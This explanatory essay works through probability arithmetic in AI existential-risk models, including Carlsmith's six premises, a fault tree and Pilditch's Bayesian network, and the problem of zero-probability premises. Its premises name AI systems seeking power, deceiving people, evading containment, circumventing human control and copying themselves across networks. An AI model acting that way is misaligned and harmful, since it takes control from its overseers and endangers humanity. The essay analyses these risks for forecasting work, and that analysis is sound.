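# Multiplying and gating probabilities in AI risk models, and why one zero premise makes the whole risk zero

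## How risk models combine the probabilities of several conditions

A risk model estimates how likely a harmful outcome is. There are no past catastrophes caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to count, so many analysts list the conditions that would all have to hold for one to occur, assign each a probability, and combine the probabilities. This is called a conjunctive model, and the conditions are its premises.

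Some analysts multiply the probabilities of the conditions. Others draw a diagram of logic gates and use software to calculate the result. With either method, one required premise with a probability of zero makes the whole estimate zero, however large the other probabilities are. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on why the premise was given a probability of zero.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

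A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is the share of cases with A in which B also holds. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings and 30% of afternoons, and on 21% of days it rains in both. The probability of a wet afternoon is 30%, but given a wet morning it is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%.

Turn the definition around and it becomes the chain rule. For three propositions:

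P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), is exact. Writing each conditional probability as a fraction makes the denominators cancel, leaving P(A and B and C) on both sides. The rule holds whether or not the propositions influence one another, because each factor already assumes everything before it. Errors come from the numbers people put into it. If mornings and afternoons are each wet 30% of the time, but more than 60% of wet mornings are followed by wet afternoons, multiplying 30% by 30% gives 9%, less than half the true chance that both are wet. The mistake is using the plain probability of a wet afternoon instead of its probability given a wet morning.

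### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the chain rule to estimate the probability that AI systems pursuing power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. The systems he considers beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

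The table gives his premises in plain words. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The running product and the last column are calculated from his percentages.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product | Probability that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
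| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Making ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
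| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He gives premise 2 a probability of 80% because he thinks it quite possible that people will do most valuable work with collections of specialised tools that never plan as agents. Premise 3 is low partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control. He admits he has not thought very much about premise 6.

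He also asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and in a May 2022 note he raised the overall figure to above 10%.

In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, which shows how a conditional probability shifts when its conditions change. Feasibility stays at 65%. The premise about the difficulty of alignment drops from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without those he expects fewer badly behaved systems to look worth deploying. He combines the remaining premises into one, at 20%. The product is 4.55%, which he again reports as about 5%.

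The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Any scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version must be at least as likely, yet Carlsmith gives it 4.55% and the six-premise version 5.14%. Raising the merged premise to about 23% would fix this. The discrepancy is about the size of a rounding error, in numbers that Carlsmith calls unstable, and readers could not have found it if he had published only a total.

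### Gates and fault trees

A necessary condition must hold for the outcome, as defined, to happen, and a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary house fire but not sufficient. Carlsmith's six premises are jointly sufficient, since the last one states that the result is a catastrophe. Each is necessary only for a catastrophe that follows his route. He acknowledges this and calls the product of their probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because someone might, for example, build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

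Logic gates express the same relations in a diagram. The output of an AND gate is true only if all its inputs are true, while an OR gate needs at least one true input. If two inputs are independent and have probabilities of 20% and 30%, the AND gate gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. The OR gate gives 20% + 30% − 6% = 44%, subtracting the 6% so that cases where both inputs are true are counted only once. If the inputs are not independent, the probability that both are true has to be calculated with the chain rule, and the result replaces the 6% in both calculations.

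A fault tree is a diagram of such gates leading up to one feared event, the "top event". The conditions that could produce the top event appear below it, and the possible causes of each condition appear below that condition. Ericson (1999) traces the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who devised it around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile; IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* dates it to 1962. It later spread to aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power.

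According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), some kind of risk or reliability calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. NASA then turned away from quantitative risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI. Their top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Directly beneath it is an AND. The AI must gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and it must then act unsafely. Each half splits into three further conditions. For the advantage:

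- it must be possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself;
- people must build a "seed AI", the starting system that can do this;
- attempts to contain it must fail.

For the unsafe action:

- human efforts to make the AI's goals safe must fail;
- the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing must deter it.

In Barrett and Baum's tree, the top event does not occur if any one of the six conditions is missing. Carlsmith's argument has the same structure, but the tree contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without substantial further research, and they offered the tree as a communication tool and a guide to action. An analyst can therefore commit to the logical structure without committing to any numbers. The tree also allows for alternatives at lower levels. For example, a project could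 build a seed AI in various ways, and these are combined with an OR because any one of them would be enough.

Catastrophe requires every condition to hold (an AND), so it is avoided if any one of them fails (an OR). Carlsmith restates his argument this way in an appendix, as the probability that things go well, and the last column of the table above shows the calculation. The chain can break at premise 1 (35%), or survive that and break at premise 2 (13%), and so on, for a total of 94.9%, which is 100% minus the 5.1% probability of catastrophe. The probability that the chain breaks at premise 1 or premise 3 is about two thirds, though the split among premises depends partly on their order.

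### A gate as a table of probabilities

Multiplication and gates are both special cases of the conditional probability table, which lists a proposition's probability for every combination of its parents being true or false. A proposition's parents are the propositions that directly affect it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of propositions joined by arrows, with such a table for each proposition that has parents.

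Toby Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, explains the idea with a toy case before moving on to a full network of eleven propositions. Pilditch works on modelling complex inference and disclaims any expertise in AI. His toy case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad rather than narrow abilities. Say there is a 30% probability that building one is feasible by some date. If it is feasible, the probability that somebody builds it is 80%. If it is not feasible, the probability is 0. The overall probability of a build adds up the two possibilities, each weighted by its likelihood:

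P(built) = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.24

The second term is zero, which leaves a two-step product. The chain rule gives P(feasible and built) = 24% without any assumptions. Treating 24% as the total probability of a build also requires the claim that nobody can build an AGI when building one is infeasible, which is true by definition here. A longer model needs a similar claim at every step. Anyone who multiplies the premises and reports the product as the total risk is assuming that the risk is zero if any premise fails.

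The pattern is easier to see with two parents. The table below compares an AND gate and an OR gate with a second version of Pilditch's toy case, which adds a parent for whether people have an incentive to build an AGI.

| Build feasible? | Incentive? | AND gate | OR gate | Toy case with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 100% | 0 |
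| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AND gate is a conditional probability table with a zero in every row except the one where all the conditions hold. The entry in that row need not be 100%. If an analyst enters 95%, the table is still a gate, but it leaves a 5% chance that the outcome doesn't occur even when every condition holds. In Pilditch's column, feasibility acts as a gate, because both rows without it are zero, while incentive only shifts the odds. A conditional probability table can represent both kinds of influence, but a plain product of premises cannot.

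Pilditch puts the probability of an incentive at 60%, and the toy case now gives 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 16.8%, down from 24%. The estimate fell because the probability of a build given feasibility changed. The first version had it at 80%, while the new entries imply an average of 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56% across cases with and without an incentive. Pilditch presents the gap as the error an analyst makes by leaving incentives out, but an analyst whose 80% already accounted for them properly would have no reason to change it, and spelling them out would leave the answer at 24%. Adding a parent does not lower an estimate by itself. Here it shows that one person cannot consistently hold both the 80% and the 56%.

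### Why analysts split a risk into premises

Pilditch uses the toy case to illustrate how separating a question into parts can help people locate their disagreement. Two people may give very different probabilities that somebody builds an AGI, but once they separate the question, they may find that they agree about feasibility and differ only over what would follow from it. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for publishing numbers. He thinks they are better than a phrase like "significant risk" for "facilitating productive disagreement", and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, later did so premise by premise.

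Changing one factor in a product changes the result in the same proportion, so readers can easily substitute their own estimates. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's other estimates but puts premise 3 at 80% instead of 40% gets a total risk of 10.3%.

The choice of premises is open to dispute. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith's argument closely but divides it into different premises, including a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith concedes that the number of premises can bias the result, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a smaller product. He replies that a short list, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong together.

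A total reported without the probabilities of its premises hides why an estimate changed. In a 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5.1% to above 10% without explaining how he had revised each premise. Only premise 3 or premise 5 could bring the total to 10% alone, and either would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. Raising any other premise to certainty would leave the total below 8%. So Carlsmith either changed his mind a great deal about alignment or about humanity's ability to recover, or he revised several probabilities at once, and readers cannot tell which from the note.

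## A Bayesian network with logic gates, worked through by hand

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* includes every number behind its estimate, all of which readers need to check it properly. Pilditch posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022 as an entry in a prize contest on AI risk. His full network gives a 1.68% probability that a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

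In spring 2023 Pilditch revised the text slightly for a second contest, keeping the network and its numbers the same. The new version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* is on Manifund, a platform for funding projects. Most entries in the network's tables are zeros, which leaves so few routes to catastrophe that a reader with a pocket calculator can get within about a tenth of a percentage point of his figure.

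### The five inputs

Five propositions have no parents, so Pilditch gives each a plain probability. He assumes that these rise steadily and reach the following values in 2070.

| Input | Meaning | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Build feasible | There is enough affordable computing power to build and run an AGI | 65% |
| Viable design | There is a design for an AGI that makes plans and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
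| Opacity | The people deploying the AGI cannot recognise its dangerous features | 50% |
| Susceptible system | The setting in which they deploy it has enough "levers" for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |
| System blindness | The people deploying it do not understand that setting well enough to notice misuse or loss of control | 40% |

Each input has an uncertainty band of plus or minus 14.16 percentage points in 2070. Pilditch uses "system" to mean the setting around the AGI, such as a company's network or an army's command structure.

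He takes the first two inputs from earlier forecasts and estimates the other three by weighing arguments. He expects AI systems to become harder to understand as they grow more complex, but he also expects better tools for inspecting them, so he puts opacity at 50%. On susceptibility, he notes that an AGI in a commercial setting might reach power stations and logistics hubs if everything is connected. But countries might respond to early accidents by cutting their systems off from one another, which would limit what an AGI could reach. He puts susceptibility at 20% and strongly recommends further research on it.

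### The six inferred propositions

Pilditch bases the rest of his network on the study of legal reasoning, where a case against a suspect depends on means, motive and opportunity. In his network, the AGI's power to cause a catastrophe is the means, a misaligned goal is the motive, and the ability to circumvent human control is the opportunity. Unlike a murder suspect, an AGI does not exist yet, so he adds a proposition that somebody builds one. He also adds incentive, meaning whether people want to build and deploy an AGI.

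The table below gives every proposition except incentive.

| Proposition | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | Viable design, system blindness | With a design: 80% if the deployers are blind to the system, 60% if they are not. Without a design: 0 |
| Circumvented control | Viable design, system blindness | The same as for a misaligned goal |
| Power | Viable design, susceptible system | 100% if both hold, otherwise 0 |
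| Build | Build feasible, viable design, incentive | If feasible and with a design: 95% with an incentive, 50% without. Otherwise 0 |
| Catastrophe | Misaligned goal, circumvented control, power, build, incentive | If the first four all hold: 95% with an incentive, 10% without. Otherwise 0 |

Power is a plain AND gate. The build and catastrophe tables also work as gates, since the outcome is impossible unless the necessary conditions hold, but when they do hold, its probability depends on incentive.

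If there is no incentive, Pilditch gives AGI a 50% chance of being built because he sees good arguments on both sides. Rivalry and curiosity might make AGI inevitable once it is feasible, but a project without committed investors might also be abandoned at its first serious setback. The 10% chance of a catastrophe without an incentive covers accidental deployment, deception by the AGI and malicious users.

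Pilditch describes his 95% probability of a catastrophe, given an incentive, as in line with Carlsmith. But Carlsmith's 95% is the probability that the permanent disempowerment of humanity, once it has happened, counts as an existential catastrophe, whereas Pilditch's is the probability that a powerful, misaligned and uncontrolled AGI leads to a catastrophe. Pilditch's number may still be reasonable, because an AGI with all of those features has already overcome most of the obstacles in Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, but it is his own judgement and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't support it.

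Incentive has four parents (opacity, misaligned goal, circumvented control and power), so its table has sixteen rows. Eight of them are identical. If the AGI is opaque, the probability of an incentive is 80% whatever the AGI is like, because nobody can see anything to worry about. If people can see its features, the probability depends on what they see:

| What people see | The AGI has the power to cause a catastrophe | It does not |
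|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal, can circumvent control | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned goal, controllable | 60% | 70% |
| No misaligned goal, can circumvent control | 30% | 70% |
| No misaligned goal, controllable | 70% | 80% |

Pilditch calls these numbers speculative. He justifies the 1% by arguing that nobody would want an AGI that will not do what they ask and that they cannot stop.

Every extra parent doubles the length of a table, and the analyst has to fill in each row. The six tables in this network have 68 rows, of which 43 contain a zero and 25 contain a number that somebody had to choose. Carlsmith needed six numbers. Pilditch colours each entry by whether it comes from logic, existing analyses or his own guesswork, and describes the guesses as plausible placeholders that experts should replace.

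### The 2070 risk by hand

A computer can evaluate the network by adding up the probabilities of every combination of the ten propositions that leads to the catastrophe. The zeros eliminate all but eight of the 1,024 combinations, because a catastrophe requires feasibility, a design, susceptibility, power, a misaligned goal, circumvented control and a build. Only system blindness, opacity and incentive can be either true or false.

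Feasibility, design and susceptibility are independent inputs, so their probabilities multiply: 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 8.45%. When a design and a susceptible system are both present, power has probability 1, so it doesn't change the product.

Misaligned goal and circumvented control both depend on system blindness, so the probability that both hold has to be calculated separately with and without it. If the deployers are blind to the system (a 40% chance), each has a probability of 80%, and both hold with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. If they are not blind (a 60% chance), each has a probability of 60%, and both hold with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives an overall probability of 0.40 × 0.64 + 0.60 × 0.36 = 47.2%.

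Multiplying the two propositions' average probabilities, 68% each, gives 46.2%. This is about one percentage point too low because the propositions share a parent, which tends to make them both true or both false.

**Incentive, build and catastrophe.** By this stage the AGI has all three dangerous features. If it is opaque (50%), the probability of an incentive is 80%, and if people can see what it is like, the probability is 1%. That makes 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 40.5%. With an incentive, somebody builds the AGI with probability 95% and it causes a catastrophe with probability 95%, or 90.25% for both. Without one, the two probabilities are 50% and 10%, or 5% for both. Together:

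0.405 × 0.9025 + 0.595 × 0.05 = 0.395

The whole calculation is then:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.0158, or about 1.58%

About 93% of the risk comes from the half of cases in which the AGI is opaque. When people can see that an AGI is powerful, misaligned and beyond their control, they almost never want it, and the remaining risk comes mostly from somebody building it anyway. Fourteen of the sixteen incentive entries do not affect the 1.58%, because they describe AGIs that lack at least one of the dangerous features. They affect only the probability that somebody builds an AGI of any kind.

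### The simulation around the network

Pilditch reports 1.68%, plus or minus 1.25 points, instead of 1.58%. His figure comes from a simulation with two loops. The outer loop moves through the years, raising the inputs as it goes. For each time point, the inner loop runs the network 10,000 times, each time drawing a new value for every uncertain probability from a distribution around its central value and recording the result. The structure of the network stays the same in every run.

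One of those draws might have feasibility at 79%, a viable design at 51% and susceptibility at 34%, each about one standard deviation from its central value. With everything else unchanged, that draw would give a risk of 2.6%. The band comes from the spread of the 10,000 results.

The difference between 1.58% and 1.68% is small, but too large to be chance, because the average of 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 1.25 points should be accurate to about 0.01 points. The result is linear in each number when the others are held fixed, so if Pilditch drew each number independently and the draws averaged to their central values, the simulation would match the hand calculation almost exactly. If the draws were independent, some of them must therefore average to something else. A likely reason is that a probability cannot fall below zero. A bell curve centred on 20% with a standard deviation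 of 14.16 points puts about 8% of its draws below zero, and discarding those raises the average susceptibility to about 22%.

These are his main results:

| Probability | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AGI | 5.61% (± 2.65) | 31.55% (± 10.02) | 58.12% (± 11.63) |
| A misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | not reported | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
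| The same, given that somebody has built an AGI | not reported | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

The probability of a build can also be worked out by hand. If there is a viable design, the probability of an incentive, averaged over every kind of AGI, is 58.1%. If a build is also feasible, its probability is 0.581 × 0.95 + 0.419 × 0.50 = 76.2%. Multiplying this by 0.65 × 0.65 gives 32.2%, close to the 31.55% in the table.

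Pilditch points out that the results grow unevenly even though the inputs rise in straight lines, which happens because the model multiplies them. If all five inputs were at half their 2070 values, the risk would be about 0.10%, a sixteenth of the full figure. The amended version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* calls the growth exponential, which is too strong. A product of straight lines grows more slowly than an exponential in the long run, and it has to flatten out as the inputs approach 100%.

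### Observing a build and assuming the conditions for one

Pilditch finds the risk given that an AGI exists by setting the build proposition to true and letting the software revise the rest of the network. The same figure follows from the definition of conditional probability. A catastrophe requires a build in this model, so the probability of both is the probability of a catastrophe. Dividing that by the probability of a build gives 1.58 / 32.2 = 4.9%. Pilditch's simulated results fit the same formula, since 1.68 / 31.55 is 5.32%.

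It is a mistake to set the probabilities of feasibility and design to 100% because an AGI needs both, and then multiply the rest. That gives 0.20 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 3.7%, about a quarter too low. The table shows the steps between this answer and the correct one, worked out by hand from Pilditch's central values.

| Assumption | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.58% |
| A build is feasible and there is a design | 3.73% |
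| As above, and somebody builds an AGI whether or not there is an incentive | 4.19% |
| Somebody has built an AGI, and nothing else is known | 4.90% |

In the network, somebody goes ahead with the build in only 76% of cases where it is feasible and a design exists. Making the build certain, while leaving the probability of an incentive unchanged, raises the risk from 3.73% to 4.19%.

The rest of the increase comes from learning that an AGI exists, which raises the probability of an incentive from 58% to 73% because somebody is more likely to build an AGI with an incentive (95%) than without one (50%). The incentive also affects the last step, because a dangerous AGI causes a catastrophe with probability 95% if people want to deploy it and 10% if they don't.

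Learning that an AGI has been built lowers the probability that it has all three dangerous features from 9.4% to 8.5%, because people who can see that an AGI is dangerous are less likely to build it. The overall risk still goes up, because the build has a larger effect on incentive.

The right number depends on the question. If a government ordered a build regardless of what anyone else wanted, the order would be no evidence about wider incentives, and 4.19% would be the better estimate. A forecaster who is told only that an AGI exists should use 4.90%. The question in Pilditch's contest was the forecaster's, so he was right to condition on the build.

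Conditioning on a build also has the advantage that feasibility and design cancel, because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Raising feasibility from 65% to 95% would lift the unconditional risk from 1.58% to 2.30% but leave the 4.90% risk given a build unchanged. This supports Pilditch's decision in 2023 to report only the results that assume a build, since he thought the rapid development of GPT models had probably made his feasibility numbers too low. His estimate of the risk given a build rises between 2070 and 2100 only because susceptibility, opacity and system blindness keep rising.

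The network does not track when things happen, a problem Pilditch raises in a footnote. An AGI built in 2069 would have one year to cause a catastrophe by 2070, while one built in 2040 would have thirty, and the network treats them alike. The problem is worse for the 2100 figure of 11.2% (6.53 divided by 58.12), which is the risk by 2100 given that AGI is built at any time up to 2100. The 2023 contest question was about an AGI built by 2070, with no deadline for the catastrophe. To answer it, the model would need to fix the build date and then follow the risk forward, and Pilditch suggests a dynamic version of the network for this.

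### Does adding an incentive premise correct an overestimate?

The estimate in Pilditch's toy case fell from 24% to 16.8% when he added incentive, but only because the new entries implied a lower probability of a build given feasibility. Adding incentive can also raise the estimate, which would have been 25.7% if he had set the probability of an incentive at 95% instead of 60%.

The extra parent is still useful, because an analyst filling in the table may discover that they chose their original number carelessly. But the correction then comes from thinking harder about incentives, which they could do without a network.

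In the full model, Pilditch treats one of Carlsmith's numbers in the same way. Carlsmith gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy the systems he is worried about. Pilditch starts from that number and lowers it when people can see danger. None of his sixteen entries is above 80%, so the average must be below 80% unless nobody ever sees anything worrying. The average is 58% given a viable design, and 40.5% for an AGI with all three dangerous features.

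Some of this reduction is justified, because Carlsmith's 80% covers dangerous and harmless systems together, and people should be less keen on a system they know to be dangerous. But Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that the incentives will be strong already include the possibility that the risks themselves will push developers towards other kinds of AI. If his 80% accounts for that possibility, Pilditch is subtracting it a second time. Using a flat 80% for incentive in the hand calculation would give a risk of 2.9% instead of 1.58%.

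Something similar happens with the first two inputs. Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that can plan and that understand power, so it covers feasibility and design together. Pilditch uses 65% for each and treats them as independent, which lowers the probability that both hold to 42%. He supports the feasibility figure with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which he takes to be about affordable computing power. But as Carlsmith reports it, her model gives a probability of more than 65% that people will develop "transformative AI" by 2070, which already requires a workable design.

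Using 65% once, for both conditions together, would raise the risk from 1.58% to 2.4%. Also using a flat 80% for incentive would raise it to 4.5%. So the headline figure is low in good part because of how Pilditch used other people's estimates in his network, and much less because of the network's structure. The only purely structural correction in the hand calculation, which accounts for the shared influence of system blindness, multiplies the result by about 1.02.

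In another footnote, Pilditch says that a separate analysis of uncertainty in the inputs reached a very similar estimate. He probably means the 1.6% that Bates reported in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, submitted to the same contest. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one defensible change to how Pilditch uses Carlsmith's numbers would move his estimate to 2.4%, and another would move it to 2.9%.

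## Why a zero in one premise makes the whole risk zero

Pilditch puts the probability of a susceptible system at 20% in 2070. Suppose a reader is sure that no setting will have enough "levers" for an AGI to cause a catastrophe, and changes the 20% to 0. Worked by hand from the central values in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, the calculation becomes:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0

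Setting susceptibility to zero lowers the estimate from 1.58% to zero, and changing the other inputs cannot raise it. Lowering susceptibility from 20% to 5% instead reduces the estimate to 0.39%, a quarter of the baseline.

### The least probable premise is a ceiling

The probability that several premises are all true is never higher than the probability of the least likely one. For example, every day with a wet morning and a wet afternoon is also a day with a wet morning, so days with both cannot outnumber days with a wet morning. The chain rule gives the same result, because every factor after the first is at most 1 and can't raise the product. This holds for any number of premises, whether or not they are independent. Dependence only affects how far below this limit the combined probability falls.

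Pilditch's lowest input is 20%, so his network can't give a risk above 20%, whatever the other inputs are. If that input were 0, the risk would also be 0.

That settles the matter for a conjunction. A risk is a conjunction only if the catastrophe cannot happen without the premise, so it helps to write the other case down. Let S stand for "the system is susceptible":

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe given S) + P(not S) × P(catastrophe given not S)

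With Pilditch's central values, the total risk is 0.20 × 7.88% + 0.80 × 0, or 1.58%. Setting P(S) to 0 removes the first term. The second term is already zero because Pilditch set power to zero in the rows of his table without a susceptible system. The risk therefore falls to zero only when the reader's zero for P(S) is combined with Pilditch's zero in the table. For a reader who is right about S but doubts the table, the total risk is P(catastrophe given not S), whatever its value.

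### Structural, empirical and rounded zeros

Some probabilities are zero by definition or logic. For example, an AGI that nobody has built cannot cause a catastrophe. These are structural zeros, and they are safe to use as long as the analyst keeps to the definition.

An empirical zero means that people looked for something and did not find it. "No AI system has ever taken over a power grid" may be an accurate record of the past, but how well it supports a probability of zero for 2070 depends on how hard people looked and on whether future systems will resemble past ones.

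Rounding can also produce zeros. If an analyst rounds to whole percentages, a susceptibility of 0.4% becomes 0. In Pilditch's network, this can hide at most 0.5% × 7.88%, or about 0.04 percentage points of risk. That is small beside 1.58%, but it is about a 1 in 2,500 chance of an existential catastrophe. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points can hide ten times as much.

All of these zeros look the same in a table, and it can be hard to tell which kind a given one is. Take the zero for power without a susceptible system. If "susceptible" covers any setting from which an AGI could reach the necessary levers by any route, the zero follows from the definition, but the 20% then has to include, for example, an AGI that copies itself from a well-isolated company into a badly isolated one. If "susceptible" describes only the setting where people first deploy the AGI, the 20% is easier to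 estimate, but the zero becomes a claim about the world that could be false. Pilditch's description fits either reading. An analyst has to use the same reading for both numbers, and cannot use the narrow one to get a low input and the broad one to justify the zero.

Pilditch gives every zero in his tables an uncertainty band of 0. He gives a band of 5 points to his 100% for power, when there is both a design and a susceptible system, to allow for an unforeseen interruption. His 95% for a build, given an incentive, also has a band of 5 points, to allow for unforeseen obstacles. So he allows for surprises that would prevent a catastrophe, but in the rows with zeros he doesn't allow for surprises that would cause one. He is more careful about incentive, where he gives 10% instead of zero for a catastrophe that nobody wanted to risk.

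### Why evidence cannot move a zero

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to state in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

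Suppose an AI system in an accounting office unexpectedly gains control of part of an electricity grid, and such an event is 100 times more likely if settings of this kind are susceptible than if they are not. Somebody who had put the probability of susceptibility at 1% now has odds of 100 to 99, or about 50%. A second, independent event of the same strength raises that to about 99%. Somebody who had put it at 0 stays at 0 even after a thousand such events, because 0 times 100 is 0.

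The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended never giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". His example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He thought one in a million was a reasonable probability for it, since anyone who gave it 0 would have to remain unconvinced even if astronauts came home with the cheese. Starting from one in a million, evidence a billion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise the probability to 99.9%.

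In a Bayesian network, a mistaken zero can also prevent the software from computing an answer. Pilditch suggests using his network backwards, by assuming a catastrophe has happened and asking which warning signs people were likely to have seen beforehand. But if susceptibility is set to 0, the catastrophe has a probability of 0 in the network, so conditioning on it requires dividing 0 by 0.

An analyst who sees the grid incident can still replace the zero with another number, and Cromwell's rule does not prevent this. But nothing in the calculation prompts the change. If the analyst had started at 1%, they would have seen the odds rise after the first incident. Because the odds stay at 0 when they start there, the analyst has to notice the problem unaided.

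### What rounding did to medical networks

The harm from a mistaken zero can be measured when there are real outcomes to compare with. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel used Hepar II, a Bayesian network for diagnosing liver disorders with 70 variables and 2,139 probabilities. They counted how often its most probable diagnosis was correct for 699 patient records. They repeated the test after rounding all the probabilities to coarser and coarser scales, and again after replacing the zeros that rounding had introduced with a very small number.

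| Possible values after rounding | Zeros among the probabilities | Correct diagnoses with the zeros | Correct diagnoses without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 point | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Steps of 10 points | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Steps of 20 points | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 50% or 100% | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 or 100% | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points halved the network's accuracy, and nearly all of the loss came from the zeros. If 4% of patients with a disease have a particular symptom, rounding turns the 4% into 0. When a patient with that disease has the symptom, the network then gives the disease a probability of zero, and no other evidence can raise it.

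In the last row, rounding reduced the repaired network's accuracy by almost 12 points, compared with 43 points when the zeros were in place. Onisko and Druzdzel say rounding barely affected the repaired network, which understates the loss in that row. They also found that rounding did less damage without the zeros in three other medical networks, which they built from public datasets.

The noise experiments in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) support the idea that exact zeros are a special problem. The experiments shifted probabilities up or down at random, using a method that can bring a number close to 0 but never all the way. Small amounts of this noise hardly changed the accuracy of a larger set of medical networks. Noise that made the probabilities more extreme, as overconfident experts tend to do, did much less harm than noise that made them less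 extreme. Pushing a small probability closer to zero apparently does fairly little harm, as long as it stays above zero.

These results only partly carry over to AI risk models. A diagnostic network combines a lot of evidence to rank the possible diseases, so as long as the true disease isn't ruled out, it matters little how small its starting probability was. Onisko and Druzdzel tried replacing zeros with 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the choice made little difference.

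The number that replaces a zero matters in a forecast because there is no evidence to correct a bad choice. Pilditch's network mostly works this way, calculating a total from its inputs. If susceptibility is 0 and a modeller changes the probability of power without a susceptible system from 0 to 1%, the risk is 0.08%. If the modeller uses 0.01% instead, the risk is a hundred times smaller. The experiments are a good reason to avoid zeros in a network that people intend to update, but a forecaster still has to work out what number to use.

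### The chance that the argument for a zero is wrong

One approach is to ask how likely the argument behind the zero is to be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for risks such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle accelerators. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, has really calculated its probability on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is:

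P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

This has the same form as the split between S and not S, but splits on whether the argument is sound instead of whether the premise is true. If an expert concludes that a disaster is impossible, the term for a sound argument is 0, but the term for an unsound argument may not be.

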